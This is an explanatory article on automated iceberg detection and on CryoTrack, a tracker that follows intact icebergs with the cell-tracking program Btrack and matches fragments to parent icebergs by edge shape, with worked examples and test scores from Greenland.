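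Because the sampling is partly random, the detector runs 50 times on each image and counts how often it labels each pixel as iceberg. It uses solidity again to choose how many times a pixel must be labelled iceberg to count as one, then removes objects smaller than 0.1 square kilometres. The detector assumes every image contains at least one iceberg, so if there are none, it mislabels some of the sea ice as iceberg.

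Evans, Faul and colleagues tested the detector in the Amundsen Sea near Thwaites Glacier, where icebergs are close together in sea ice. They chose eight images from October 2019 to September 2020 and outlined 4,106 icebergs by hand in the central part of the images. They calculated precision (the share of detections that are correct), recall (the share of real icebergs that the detector found) and F1 (the harmonic mean of the two).

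| What they counted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 98% | 94% | 0.96 |
| Whole icebergs | about 70% | 78% | 0.73 |

The detector was very good at measuring how much of the sea icebergs covered, but less good at separating one iceberg from another. It split one large iceberg with a rough surface into 55 objects, and on three dates it merged the rubble in front of Thwaites Glacier into a single giant iceberg. Precision for whole icebergs varied with the season, from 84% in November to 46% in April.

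If a detector splits an intact iceberg into 55 objects, a tracker could wrongly record them as fragments of an iceberg that has just broken up. If the detector merges neighbouring icebergs, the tracker could lose several tracks at once.

Ben Evans told Refractor, a technology website, that the method was as accurate as the alternatives and outperformed most of them "without the need for human input". The results support this when accuracy is measured by iceberg area. The detector found 94% of the area, while Silva and Bigg's program found 70% on different images. But Barbat's detector had much higher published scores for detecting whole icebergs, with a precision of 98% and a recall of 97%.

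Evans, Faul and colleagues thought those scores might be too generous, because Barbat's team had looked for errors in the finished results instead of comparing them with outlines drawn independently. They tried a similar check on four of their own images. Precision rose from 69% to 81% when they accepted incomplete or merged icebergs, but stayed at 69% when they accepted only correct ones. The two detectors also worked on different seas, and icebergs were probably harder to detect in the crowded water near Thwaites.

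The detector found many icebergs that the named lists leave out. It found an average of 3,722 in the part of the Amundsen Sea that all eight images covered. About 99% were smaller than 10 square kilometres, but these made up only about a third of the total iceberg area.

### What came next

Newer detectors have extended this work to other waters. In 2025 Jafari, Taylor and Karami presented a machine-learning method for finding icebergs in sea ice off eastern Canada, and the 2026 map of grounded icebergs covers the whole Antarctic coast.

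For tracking, CryoTrack superseded the earlier programs in January 2026 by adding links between parent icebergs and their fragments. It still matches whole shapes, which works well while an iceberg stays intact, and its first stage follows icebergs in much the same way as Barbat's and Koo's trackers did.

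## CryoTrack's first stage: following icebergs that keep their shape

CryoTrack first follows each iceberg for as long as it keeps roughly the same shape, producing a path called a tracklet. It then links tracklets across break-ups. For the first stage, Evans and colleagues used Btrack, an existing open-source program that biologists use to follow living cells under a microscope.

### Why the team used a cell tracker

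Most tracking software follows objects that stay in one piece, such as people in a street. Cells are more like icebergs. They move, change shape, divide and die, and hundreds of similar ones may be in view at once. Biologists also want to know which cell came from which, so their programs link each daughter cell to its mother and build a family tree.

In *Automated Deep Lineage Tree Analysis Using a Bayesian Single Cell Tracking Approach*, Ulicna, Vallardi and colleagues (2021) tested Btrack on 44 films of dog kidney cells, each about 80 hours long. It followed more than 20,000 cells and arranged them in 5,325 family trees, some eight generations deep. They checked a sample of these trees against ones drawn by people. Without correction by hand, Btrack recovered more than 90% of the cells' paths, and over 99% of the observations in its trees were right. Alan Lowe, the study's senior author,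 also co-wrote the CryoTrack paper and developed Btrack further for the iceberg work.

Icebergs are harder to follow than these cells. The microscope took a picture every four minutes, so a cell had little time to move or change between pictures. An iceberg can drift hundreds of kilometres between satellite images, which come at irregular intervals. Iceberg areas in the Canadian database also vary by a factor of about 100,000. Ulicna and colleagues had trained a neural network to recognise from the images when a cell was about to divide, and Btrack used this to predict splits. CryoTrack has no such warning because it works without images.

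Icebergs differ from cells most in how they split. A cell normally divides into two, and cell trackers rely on this. Btrack can test whether a tracklet has split into two daughters, but not into three or more. It would be unable to test for a split like that of the large Petermann ice island, which broke into three pieces in October 2010.

Newer cell trackers have the same limit. *Trackastra* (Gallusser and Weigert, 2024) presents a tracker based on a transformer, the kind of neural network used in large language models. The tracker learns from human-annotated examples to estimate how likely any two cells in a short run of frames are to belong together. It then adds links, starting with the most likely, but never gives a cell more than one parent or two children. Evans and colleagues knew of no tracker in any field designed for larger splits, so they wrote their own method for linking fragments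 and used Btrack only for intact icebergs.

Evans and colleagues also had a practical reason not to use Trackastra, which has to be trained on annotated examples. One of its training sets contained about 100,000 bacteria and 9,000 divisions. They did not have the radar images used to make the Canadian outlines, and knew of no other suitable data. They may have been able to manage without the images, because most of what Trackastra uses about a cell (its position, area and a simple measure of shape) can be calculated from an outline. But a tracker trained on ice islands from Petermann might have learned patterns that don't apply elsewhere. Btrack needs no training on icebergs, which should make CryoTrack easier to use in other seas, although people still have to choose its settings.

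### Every outline becomes 256 points

CryoTrack's input is a set of iceberg outlines, each with the date of its image. The team used only the outlines and dates because every detection method can supply an outline. Some detection programs also supply the brightness or texture of the ice, but others don't, and these values would differ between radar images and ordinary photographs.

An operator who outlines a large iceberg by clicking along its edge might leave a few hundred points, while a detection program that follows the edge of every pixel could produce tens or even hundreds of thousands. CryoTrack therefore replaces each outline with 256 points, equally spaced along the edge.

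An iceberg 20 kilometres long and 10 wide has a perimeter of 60 kilometres, so its points are about 234 metres apart. On a square iceberg with sides of 500 metres, they are only about 8 metres apart. This spacing is much finer than the detail in the radar images, so most of the points on the small iceberg must lie on straight lines between an operator's clicks.

Both referees questioned this during peer review. One asked whether a large iceberg should have more points because its shape is more complex, and the other suggested keeping the distance between points the same for all icebergs.

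Evans and colleagues replied that placing points a fixed distance apart would take too much computing. To match fragments, CryoTrack compares short stretches of one outline with short stretches of another. Two outlines of 256 points each require about 256 × 256 = 65,536 comparisons. With a point every 8 metres, the large iceberg in the example would have about 7,700 points, and matching two icebergs of that size would take roughly 59 million comparisons. Antarctic icebergs can be much larger.

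They also argued that a fixed number of points favours matches between icebergs of similar size, because the bumps that CryoTrack measures then tend to be bigger in metres on a large iceberg. Points at equal distances could make large and small icebergs harder to tell apart if, as they suspected, iceberg edges are somewhat fractal, meaning that a short stretch of edge looks much like a long one when enlarged. They acknowledged that there was little evidence for this. They also accepted that equal distances might work better for matching a small fragment to a much larger parent, but gave priority to large icebergs because these carry the most fresh water.

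The argument about computing is the stronger of the two. But neither the objection nor the reply matters much for tracking intact icebergs, because the shape description CryoTrack uses for them leaves out fine detail.

### 706 dates, and mostly missing data

Evans and colleagues tested CryoTrack on Petermann's fjord and the waters around it, including Nares Strait, which make up part of the area in the Canadian database. Most of the ice islands came from this part, which also had the most crowded water and the largest number of very small icebergs. They expected icebergs to be hardest to track there.

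No single satellite image covered the whole area, so the team listed every date on which at least one iceberg had been outlined anywhere in it and numbered the dates in order. This gave 706 time steps between 2008 and 2013.

Suppose a satellite photographs the fjord on a Monday and the southern end of the strait on the following Friday, with no images in between. Monday becomes step 1 and Friday step 2. An iceberg in the fjord has an outline at step 1 but none at step 2, although it may not have moved. CryoTrack has to allow for such gaps at every step, because most of the area is unobserved on any given date.

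The steps also differ in length. The 706 dates span about five and a half years and are on average just under three days apart, but one step may last a day and the next a week. CryoTrack treats both as one step. One referee called this a clear limitation. Evans and colleagues agreed that their treatment of time was simplistic and said a better one was a problem for future work. The limitation becomes more serious as the area grows, because each new image then covers a smaller share of it. This was one reason they chose a fairly small area.

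### Five numbers for each iceberg

CryoTrack first reduces each outline to five numbers, or features, which btrack uses instead of comparing the outlines point by point. Three of them are the iceberg's area, length and perimeter. These mainly describe size, so two icebergs with quite different shapes can have similar values. The other two describe the shape in more detail.

To obtain them, CryoTrack starts with elliptic Fourier descriptors, which represent a closed outline as a sum of waves. Imagine a point that travels once around the iceberg's edge. Its east–west position, x, rises and falls during the trip, and so does its north–south position, y. If t is the distance travelled and T is the whole perimeter, then

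x(t) = x₀ + Σ [aₙ cos(2πnt/T) + bₙ sin(2πnt/T)]

y(t) = y₀ + Σ [cₙ cos(2πnt/T) + dₙ sin(2πnt/T)]

where n runs from 1 to 10. The constants x₀ and y₀ only fix where the iceberg is, so CryoTrack leaves them out. The terms with n = 1 trace an ellipse. The terms with n = 2 complete two cycles during the trip and change the ellipse into a less regular shape, and each higher value of n adds finer detail.

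The software package pyefd fits these waves and returns four coefficients, a, b, c and d, for each value of n, so ten values of n give 40 numbers. CryoTrack adjusts these numbers so that they stay the same when the iceberg rotates but still change when its size does. Unlike the sorted distances in Barbat's tracker, they preserve the order of the bends around the iceberg's edge.

The shortest of the ten waves repeats ten times around the edge. On the iceberg with a 60-kilometre perimeter, it is 6 kilometres long, so a notch a few hundred metres wide hardly affects the coefficients. This is useful at this stage because CryoTrack should still recognise an iceberg after it has melted a little or shed pieces too small to detect. The 256 points are also plenty, because even the shortest wave has more than 25 per repeat.

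Forty numbers would outweigh the three simple features, so CryoTrack uses UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) to compress the 40 to two. UMAP treats each outline as a point in a 40-dimensional space and finds its nearest neighbours there. It then places all the outlines on a flat map and repeatedly adjusts their positions so that, as far as possible, neighbours in the original space are also close together on the map. The two features are an outline's coordinates on this map.

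The coordinates are useful only for comparison, because outlines with similar shapes should have similar coordinates. They have no physical meaning of their own, so a high value on one axis doesn't mean that an iceberg is especially long or jagged. Reducing an outline to coordinates inevitably loses some information, and two different shapes can occasionally have similar coordinates.

Finally, CryoTrack rescales all five features to run from 0 to 1. Btrack's *Using features during tracking* warns that the program does not do this automatically. Without rescaling, an area in square metres would be millions of times larger than a map coordinate and would dominate every comparison.

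If the rescaling is linear, as seems likely, it almost removes the differences in area between small icebergs. The largest Petermann island measured 293 square kilometres, so icebergs of 1 and 2 square kilometres would have rescaled areas of about 0.003 and 0.007. For small icebergs, the tracker would have to rely mainly on the other features.

### How similar are two icebergs?

Btrack compares two icebergs by the cosine distance between their lists of features. If the lists are u and v, the distance is

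d(u, v) = 1 − Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σ uᵢ² × √Σ vᵢ²)

where each sum runs over the five features. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when they are drawn as arrows from the same starting point. Arrows that point the same way have a distance of 0. Since none of the features is negative, the distance can't be more than 1.

For example, an iceberg might have the features 0.30, 0.40, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.20, and a new outline of it might differ only in the first feature, area, which is 5% higher at 0.315. The sum in the numerator is then 0.7770, and the product in the denominator is 0.7771. The distance, calculated from the unrounded values, is about 0.00013.

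Cosine distance depends on the direction of the arrows and ignores their length. If every feature of one iceberg were half that of another, the distance between them would be 0. This is unlikely to happen often, because the map coordinates do not shrink with an iceberg's size, but the measure is still less sensitive to size than the three simple features might suggest.

Evans and colleagues used the operators' identifications to check how well the features separated icebergs. The median distance was 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ between outlines of the same iceberg and 0.05 between outlines of different icebergs, about 16 million times as large. As angles, these distances are roughly 0.005 and 18 degrees.

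The gap is probably so wide largely because operators copied outlines from one image to the next. When the same person redrew an outline from scratch, the area differed by 5.3% on average. In the example above, changing the area alone by 5% gave a distance of 0.00013, which is about 40,000 times the median for the same iceberg but still nearly 400 times smaller than the median for different icebergs. Outlines from a detection program would therefore narrow the gap a great deal, but it might well remain wide enough for tracking.

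Half of the pairs of different icebergs differed by less than 0.05, and a tracker goes wrong when one of these lookalikes is nearby. The medians also do not show how often that happens.

### How Btrack decides which iceberg is which

At each time step, Btrack has N tracklets from earlier steps and M new outlines. It sets up a table with N rows, one for each known iceberg, and M + 1 columns. The first M columns are for the new outlines, and the last is for the possibility that the iceberg is lost, meaning that none of the new outlines belongs to it. Every entry starts with the same probability, 1/(M + 1).

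Btrack then updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For each pair, it needs two quantities. One is p, the probability of seeing such similar features if the outline really is that iceberg. The other is q, the probability of seeing them if it isn't, which is a setting that the user chooses. After Btrack has gone through all the outlines, the probabilities in a row come to

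P(outline i) = (pᵢ/q) / (1 + Σ pⱼ/q)

P(lost) = 1 / (1 + Σ pⱼ/q)

where the sums run over all the new outlines. Btrack chooses the most probable entry in each row. An outline that matches no known iceberg starts a new tracklet.

In an invented example, two icebergs, A and B, are already known, and a new image shows three outlines. A has drifted 12 kilometres and kept its shape, so outline 1 resembles it closely. B has broken in two, and outlines 2 and 3 are the pieces. The table has two rows and four columns, and each entry starts at 25%.

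Suppose that q is 0.1, the value in Btrack's sample settings for cells, and that p for iceberg A is 0.88 with outline 1 and 0.01 with each of the others. Dividing by q gives 8.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With the 1 for "lost", these add up to 10, so the probability of outline 1 is 8.8/10 = 88%. For iceberg B, suppose p is 0.01, 0.05 and 0.04. Dividing by q gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to 2 with the 1 for "lost".

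| Known iceberg | Outline 1 | Outline 2 | Outline 3 | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| B | 5% | 25% | 20% | 50% |

Btrack adds outline 1 to A's tracklet. It marks B as lost because neither piece resembles B enough, and it starts new tracklets for outlines 2 and 3. Even if both pieces had resembled B, Btrack could have linked only one of them to B, since it picks a single entry from each row.

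CryoTrack has no fixed cut-off like the 80% similarity in Barbat's and Koo's trackers, but its setting for q has much the same effect. Under its formulas, an outline can be chosen over "lost" only if its p is greater than q. When a referee asked how much an iceberg could change before CryoTrack stopped recognising it, and whether there was a threshold, Evans and colleagues answered that there wasn't one and that the outcome depended on the probabilities.

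### Why the team switched off the motion model

Btrack normally uses movement as well as appearance. It predicts where a cell will be in the next frame by assuming that the cell keeps its recent speed and direction. It then gives a cell at the predicted position a higher probability of being the same cell than one elsewhere.

Evans and colleagues switched this prediction off because icebergs move too unpredictably and the time steps are uneven. An iceberg drifting at 8 kilometres a day covers 8 kilometres in a one-day step and 56 in a one-week step, but Btrack would predict the same distance for both. The iceberg may also run aground and stop, or freeze into sea ice.

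Instead, they set a search radius of 100 kilometres. Btrack's *Dealing with very large datasets* recommends such a limit mainly to save time when each frame has more than about a thousand cells. For icebergs, the limit also rules out matches with lookalikes on the far side of the study area. Within that radius, distance doesn't affect the probability of a match, so a lookalike 90 kilometres away gets the same probability as an equally similar one 5 kilometres away.

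Evans and colleagues chose the 100-kilometre radius by experiment. They noted that a larger radius would tend to produce more wrong links and a smaller one would miss more of the right ones. The radius stays the same however much time has passed, so it is very generous after one day but may be too small after two weeks. In two weeks, an ice island moving in a straight line at the average speed of those from 2010 would travel about 113 kilometres.

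The team also left out Btrack's final step, which reconsiders all the tracklets together and looks for the most likely explanation of how each one began and ended. This step depends on the motion model and allows an object to split only into two. But it also tests whether an object has entered or left at the edge of the picture, and CryoTrack lost that ability.

### When an iceberg disappears for a while

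An iceberg that Btrack marks as lost may have been outside the latest images, so Btrack keeps its tracklet open for six more time steps and fills the gap with placeholders. The tracklet continues if a matching outline appears in that time and ends if none does.

Six steps last about 17 days on average, slightly longer than the two weeks that the Canadian operators aimed for between views of the same place. But their length varies, which is a weakness. If satellites photographed other parts of the area on six days in a row, the tracklet of an unobserved iceberg could end within a week, before any satellite had photographed the iceberg's own part again. During a quiet period, six steps could last much longer, which would give the iceberg more time to change and drift out of range.

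The buffer also helps when two icebergs touch and a detection program outlines them as one. Evans and colleagues told a referee that both icebergs would then seem to disappear and a new one would take their place. If they separated within six steps, Btrack would probably recognise them and continue their original tracklets. If they stayed together longer, the combined outline would keep its own tracklet, and CryoTrack would treat their eventual separation as a break-up.

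In the invented example, no later outline matches iceberg B, so its tracklet ends after six steps. The two pieces have their own tracklets by then, but nothing yet connects them to B.

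## CryoTrack's second stage: matching fragments to their parent

CryoTrack's second stage matches the two pieces of iceberg B to their parent. It rotates and moves each piece until part of its edge lines up with B's old outline, then checks whether the piece fits inside the outline.

Matching the fragments is harder than solving an ordinary puzzle because CryoTrack works only with outlines, so there is no picture to help. Melting has also worn the edges, and some pieces have melted away or are too small to outline. Evans and colleagues therefore did not expect any stretch of edge to match perfectly, or the pieces' areas to add up to the parent's.

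### Which icebergs need a parent

When Btrack cannot match an iceberg to any earlier one, it starts a new tracklet, and CryoTrack looks for the iceberg's parent. Evans and colleagues reasoned that such an iceberg has most probably broken off a larger one, especially if it is far from any glacier. An iceberg near a glacier may have just calved from it, and CryoTrack has no outline of the glacier's front to compare it with, which led to many wrong matches in the Greenland test.

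The parent may have vanished, as B did, so its tracklet ended shortly before the new iceberg appeared. Or it may still be there but have lost enough area to account for the new iceberg. For example, an iceberg that has shrunk from 120 to 104 square kilometres could have produced a new one of 15 square kilometres, but not one of 30. In either case, CryoTrack searches back no more than six time steps.

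When the parent iceberg survives the break, CryoTrack takes an extra step. It uses the parent's last outline from before the break as the candidate parent, and adds the parent's current outline to the candidate children. The current outline fills most of the old one, leaving a gap of about 16 square kilometres where the new iceberg has to fit. Without this step, CryoTrack could place the new iceberg where the parent is still intact.

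### Where a fragment could have come from

CryoTrack rules out parents in the wrong place before it compares any edges. Btrack's fixed search radius of 100 kilometres would include many icebergs that fit only by coincidence, so the second stage uses observed drift to estimate where the fragment probably came from.

CryoTrack starts with the movements that Btrack recorded. If a tracklet has a gap of several time steps, CryoTrack divides the distance equally between them. It then fits a smooth surface through all these movements and reads off the typical drift per time step at each point of a 25 × 25 grid, which gives a map of arrows. To find a fragment's likely origin, CryoTrack starts at the nearest grid point and follows the arrows backwards, one for each time step since the candidate parent was last in view.

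Icebergs don't follow the typical drift exactly, so CryoTrack puts a bell curve around the estimated origin, with a standard deviation (σ) of 5,000 metres. Evans and colleagues chose this as a compromise between the standard deviations of the mapped drift, which were about 3,400 metres in one direction and 8,700 in the other. CryoTrack rescales the curve's values to run from 0 to 1 and keeps a candidate parent only if the value at its location is above 0.05.

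For a single time step, a standard bell curve with its peak at 1 has the value

P(r) = exp(−r² / 2σ²)

at a distance r from the estimated origin. A candidate 8 kilometres away gets 0.28 and stays on the list, while one 15 kilometres away gets 0.01 and drops out. The limit of 0.05 corresponds to about 12 kilometres. A circle of that radius has less than 2% of the area of Btrack's search circle. The search area grows when more time steps have passed, because CryoTrack accumulates the uncertainty from each one.

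CryoTrack switches off Btrack's motion model, which extends each iceberg's recent path, but still uses drift at this stage. The drift map combines the movements of many icebergs, and CryoTrack uses it only to shorten the list of possible parents, not to choose between those that remain.

The unequal time steps are still a problem. If one step lasts a week and the arrows mostly reflect shorter steps, a fragment's true parent may be outside the search area. CryoTrack then can't link the two, however well they fit. The map also has only one arrow for each place, so it doesn't distinguish summer from winter, when sea ice may hold the icebergs still.

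### Turning an edge into a row of numbers

CryoTrack next looks for a stretch of the fragment's edge that resembles a stretch of the parent's. It first draws a smooth version of each outline, using the same kind of waves as in the first stage but five rather than ten. This time it keeps the fine detail that the smooth version leaves out.

For each of the 256 points on the real outline, CryoTrack measures the distance to the nearest point on the smooth outline. The distance is negative where the real outline is farther from the iceberg's centre, so a headland that sticks out by 40 metres becomes −40 and a notch 20 metres deep becomes 20.

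The resulting 256 numbers describe the bumps and notches in order around the edge. They do not include the iceberg's position or orientation, so CryoTrack can compare two edges however far the icebergs have drifted or turned. *Icebergs, Genealogy and Jigsaw Puzzles* (Evans, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), an early summary of the project, presents this as a main advantage of the method.

However, the smooth outline depends on the whole shape, which differs between a fragment and its parent, so their numbers will differ somewhat even along an edge they share. During peer review, a referee raised the related concern that two identical icebergs could produce different numbers if the 256 points fell in different places along the edge. Evans and colleagues accepted this but did not expect it to have much effect, provided that CryoTrack always places the points the same way.

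CryoTrack compares ten neighbouring points of the fragment with ten of the parent, then moves along by one point and compares again. Suppose B was 20 kilometres long and 10 wide, and its larger piece is 12 by 10. Ten points cover about 2.1 kilometres of B's edge but only 1.5 kilometres of the piece's, because the piece has a shorter perimeter. Comparing longer stretches would take more computing and work less well for small icebergs, while shorter ones would contain too little detail.

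### Dynamic time warping

CryoTrack compares the two stretches using dynamic time warping, as de Boer's program did. Their points are spaced differently, so a headland might be at the second point of one stretch and the third point of the other. Comparing the first point with the first, the second with the second and so on would therefore be too strict.

Dynamic time warping was first used to compare speech patterns in automatic speech recognition, according to Mueller's *Dynamic Time Warping* (2007). It can match two recordings of a word even if one speaker drags out a vowel, because one point in a sequence may pair with several neighbouring points in the other. The first points must pair with each other, as must the last, and the pairs must stay in order without leaving out any point.

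Let x₁, x₂, … and y₁, y₂, … be the two sequences, and let D(n, m) be the lowest possible cost of pairing the first n points of x with the first m points of y. Then

D(n, m) = (xₙ − yₘ)² + min{D(n−1, m), D(n, m−1), D(n−1, m−1)}

with D(0, 0) = 0 and with D(n, 0) and D(0, m) infinite for all other n and m. The squared term is the cost of pairing the latest two points. The minimum is the cost of the cheapest way to get there: by moving on one point in x, in y or in both. If x has N points and y has M, the distance between them is √D(N, M). The squares and the final square root follow Meert, in *Dynamic Time Warping (DTW)*, the documentation of the software package that CryoTrack uses.

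This small example uses stretches of four points instead of ten and measures in tens of metres. The parent's numbers are 0, −4, 2, 0, representing a headland of 40 metres followed by a notch of 20 metres. The fragment's numbers are 0, 0, −4, 1, representing the same headland one point later, followed by a shallower notch. The table gives D for every pair of points.

| | Fragment: 0 | Fragment: 0 | Fragment: −4 | Fragment: 1 |
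|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent: 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 17 |
| Parent: −4 | 16 | 16 | **0** | 25 |
| Parent: 2 | 20 | 20 | 36 | **1** |
| Parent: 0 | 20 | 20 | 36 | **2** |

The squared difference is 0 in the cell where the two headlands meet. The neighbouring cells above, to the left and diagonally above-left contain 16, 16 and 0, and the smallest of these is 0, so D is 0 + 0 = 0. In the cell where the notches meet, the squared difference is (2 − 1)² = 1 and the smallest neighbour is the 0 just calculated, so D is 1 + 0 = 1. In the last cell, the squared difference is (0 − 1)² = 1 and the smallest neighbour is 1, so D is 1 + 1 = 2.

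The distance is √2 ≈ 1.4, or about 14 metres. A strict point-by-point comparison would give √(0 + 16 + 36 + 1) ≈ 7.3, or 73 metres, and would suggest that the edges had little in common.

Trying every pairing would also find the best one, but the number of pairings grows exponentially with the length of the sequences, according to AudioLabs' *Dynamic Time Warping (DTW)*. Two stretches of four points have 63 allowed pairings, and two stretches of ten have about 1.5 million. For the ten-point stretches, the formula gives the same result with only 10 × 10 = 100 cells. This reduction is essential because CryoTrack makes about 65,000 such comparisons for each fragment and possible parent.

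This flexibility can also produce false matches. As Mueller notes, one point can pair with a long run of points in the other sequence, so a narrow spike can match a broad headland of the same height. Meert's package has optional limits on such stretching, but Evans and colleagues do not list them among CryoTrack's settings. Two nearly smooth stretches of edge will also match well, even if they were never part of the same iceberg. A low distance therefore only suggests where the fragment might belong, and CryoTrack has to test the match.

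### Moving the fragment into place

CryoTrack takes the pair of stretches with the lowest distance and goes back to the map coordinates of their points. It calculates the rotation R and the shift s that make

Σ |R pᵢ + s − qᵢ|²

as small as possible, where the pᵢ are the fragment's ten points and the qᵢ are the parent's. It then applies the same rotation and shift to the whole fragment, which places it on top of the parent's old outline.

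At this point, the position of a 12-kilometre-long fragment is based on 1.5 kilometres of edge. A one-degree error in the rotation will put a corner 15 kilometres away about 260 metres out of place.

CryoTrack corrects such errors with iterative closest point. *ICP registration*, a tutorial for the 3D software Open3D, explains that this method turns a rough alignment into a tight one. It pairs each point of one shape with the closest point of the other, calculates the small rotation and shift that bring the pairs closer together, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. CryoTrack uses all the points of both outlines, not only the ten that matched.

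CryoTrack then checks that the fragment fits inside the parent, with more than 96% of the fragment's area overlapping the parent's old outline. Otherwise, it rejects the position and tries the pair of stretches with the next-lowest distance. It continues until a position passes or it has tried the better-matching half of all the pairs, which can take more than 30,000 attempts. If no position passes, it does not link the fragment to that parent.

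Evans and colleagues found the 96% limit by experiment. Limits below 96% allowed more wrong matches. They also made later fragments harder to place, because they left a less accurate picture of the space remaining in the parent.

The limit is much stricter for small fragments than for large ones. The larger piece of B has an area of 120 square kilometres, so up to 4.8 square kilometres may stick out. It shares 34 kilometres of edge with B, so that whole edge could be about 140 metres too far out and the piece would still pass. For a fragment 500 metres square that shares three of its sides with its parent, the margin is less than 7 metres. A typical radar image in the Canadian database shows details only down to about 100 metres. If a detection program drew each outline afresh, small errors could therefore exclude many true fragments of this size.

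### Choosing between parents

A fragment may fit inside several possible parents. CryoTrack ranks them by the root mean squared error of the fit,

RMSE = √(Σ dᵢ² / K)

where the dᵢ are the distances between paired points and K is the number of pairs. It counts only inliers, which are pairs close enough to be a plausible match.

CryoTrack has to leave out the other pairs because part of a fragment's edge is new. If three points lie 20, 30 and 40 metres from the parent's edge, the error is 31 metres. A fourth point, on the fresh break, might be 900 metres from the nearest part of the parent's old edge. Including it would raise the error to 451 metres, even though the fragment was in the right place.

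But the error alone does not measure how much of the edge matched. A parent that matches a fragment closely along 2 kilometres can score better than one that matches it fairly well along 30. Open3D also calculates the share of points that have a match, which it calls fitness. Evans and colleagues describe ranking by the error only, so matching a longer stretch does not improve a parent's rank in CryoTrack.

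### Fitting several fragments into one parent

When several new icebergs appear together, CryoTrack starts with the largest. It compares this iceberg with every larger candidate parent in the search area and chooses the one with the lowest error. It then cuts the fragment's shape out of the parent's old outline and puts the rest back on the list of candidate parents. If the rest is in two or more parts, each becomes a candidate. CryoTrack then repeats the process with the next-largest iceberg.

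For B, the larger piece is placed first, which leaves a space of 8 by 10 kilometres. Only 26 of the smaller piece's 36 kilometres of edge matched the original iceberg, because the other 10 ran along the break. The edge of the larger piece now forms that side of the space, so the smaller piece can match the space all the way round.

CryoTrack places large fragments first because they usually have a long stretch of old edge and fit in few positions. Once they are in place, the space left for the smaller ones is better defined. A small fragment placed first could go almost anywhere inside the parent and might block the place where a large one belongs.

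The procedure continues until every new iceberg has a parent or no acceptable fit remains. An iceberg without a parent starts its own lineage.

Evans and colleagues describe this method as greedy, meaning it makes the best available choice at each step and never revises it. If CryoTrack puts the largest fragment into the wrong parent, it cuts a hole in an iceberg that may not have broken up at all. It also leaves too much space in the true parent, where an unrelated iceberg may then fit. Evans and colleagues plan to replace the method with one that compares all possible matches with each other and with other explanations, such as an iceberg drifting in from outside the study area.

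### When an iceberg gets a new identity

CryoTrack gives every iceberg an identity number and records its parent and its root, the first iceberg in its lineage. An iceberg can have many children but only one parent.

An iceberg's number changes only when CryoTrack detects a fragmentation, which it defines as two or more icebergs sharing a parent. An iceberg can therefore lose a third of its area and keep its number, as long as CryoTrack finds no other iceberg that fits into the missing part. But if CryoTrack finds one small piece that broke off, both the piece and the almost unchanged iceberg get new numbers.

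The US National Ice Center lets an iceberg keep its name after a piece breaks off. When D-15C broke off D-15B, the larger part remained D-15B. CryoTrack would have ended D-15B's identity and recorded it as the parent of two new icebergs. Its lineages are therefore complete, but the path of a large iceberg may be split into many short sections. To follow the main body of ice, a researcher has to pick the largest child at every break.

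Evans and colleagues converted the Canadian database to the same system, so that they could compare its lineages with CryoTrack's.

### An invented family tree

Suppose B is number 20 and covers 200 square kilometres when a satellite last observes it, at time step 41. At step 42, two new icebergs of 120 and 78 square kilometres appear nearby. Both fit inside B's old outline, so CryoTrack numbers them 21 and 22 and records 20 as their parent. The missing 2 square kilometres have melted or crumbled away.

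At step 58, iceberg 21 has shrunk to 104 square kilometres. It still looks similar enough to the previous iceberg 21 for Btrack to continue its tracklet, but a new iceberg of 15 square kilometres has appeared 9 kilometres away, which triggers a search. CryoTrack fits the current outline of iceberg 21 into its previous one, and the new iceberg's outline into the remaining gap. Two icebergs now share a parent, so the larger becomes number 23 and the smaller number 24.

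Iceberg 22 loses a corner of 20 square kilometres at step 63, and the lost ice breaks into pieces too small to outline. The change is too great for Btrack, which ends the tracklet and starts a new one for the remaining 58 square kilometres. CryoTrack fits the new outline into the old one but finds no second child, so its rules don't count the change as a fragmentation and the iceberg keeps the number 22.

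At step 65, an iceberg of 40 square kilometres drifts in from the north. It does not fit into any candidate parent, so it becomes number 25 and starts a new lineage.

| Identity | Area when first seen (km²) | Parent | Root | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | none | 20 | Broke into 21 and 22 |
| 21 | 120 | 20 | 20 | Broke into 23 and 24 |
| 22 | 78 | 20 | 20 | Shrank to 58 km² |
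| 23 | 104 | 21 | 20 | Still drifting |
| 24 | 15 | 21 | 20 | Still drifting |
| 25 | 40 | none | 25 | Still drifting |

Months later, a researcher who finds iceberg 24 can trace it to iceberg 21 and then to iceberg 20, although it has less than a tenth of the original iceberg's area and may look nothing like it. The three surviving members of the family have a combined area of 177 square kilometres. The other 23 square kilometres have disappeared from the record, most of them when iceberg 22 lost its corner. CryoTrack cannot tell that this ice broke off and drifted away instead of melting in place.

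## The test on Greenland icebergs and the peer review, 2025

To test CryoTrack on real family trees, Evans and colleagues gave it the outlines from Petermann's fjord and Nares Strait without the links the Canadian operators had made between them. CryoTrack made its own links over the 706 time steps, and the team compared the two sets. CryoTrack did well at following intact icebergs and tracing large ones to their origin, but it found only about a third of the links between fragments and their parents.

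### How the test worked

A link between two outlines counts as correct if both CryoTrack and the operators made it, as false if only CryoTrack did, and as missed if only the operators did. Evans and colleagues calculated the general scores with traccuracy, a free software package for evaluating cell trackers, and devised additional scores specifically for icebergs.

In this test, CryoTrack worked from the same hand-drawn outlines that the team used for scoring, so its input had no missed icebergs and no patches of sea ice mistaken for icebergs. Its scores would probably be lower with outlines from a detection program.

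The team also chose CryoTrack's settings and measured its performance on the same icebergs. This tends to raise scores, because the settings may work less well on other icebergs. The effect is probably modest here, since CryoTrack has only a few settings and does not learn from the operators' links, and the team noticed no abrupt changes when they varied the settings for matching fragments. But they published scores only for the final combination, so the gain from tuning is unknown. They could have kept back another part of the Canadian database, such as Baffin Bay, for a separate test.

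They write that, during tuning, a larger search area for parents raised precision and lowered recall. One would expect the opposite, which is what they report for Btrack's search radius, so they may have swapped the two words.

### The scores

All the measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect tracker would score 1 on each.

| Measure | What it measures | Full area | Without the fjord |
|---|---|---|---|
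| Tracking accuracy | How little work it would take to correct the result by hand | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Target effectiveness | How much of an operator's track the best-matching CryoTrack track covers | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Track purity | How much of a CryoTrack track belongs to one operator's track | 0.87 | 0.88 |
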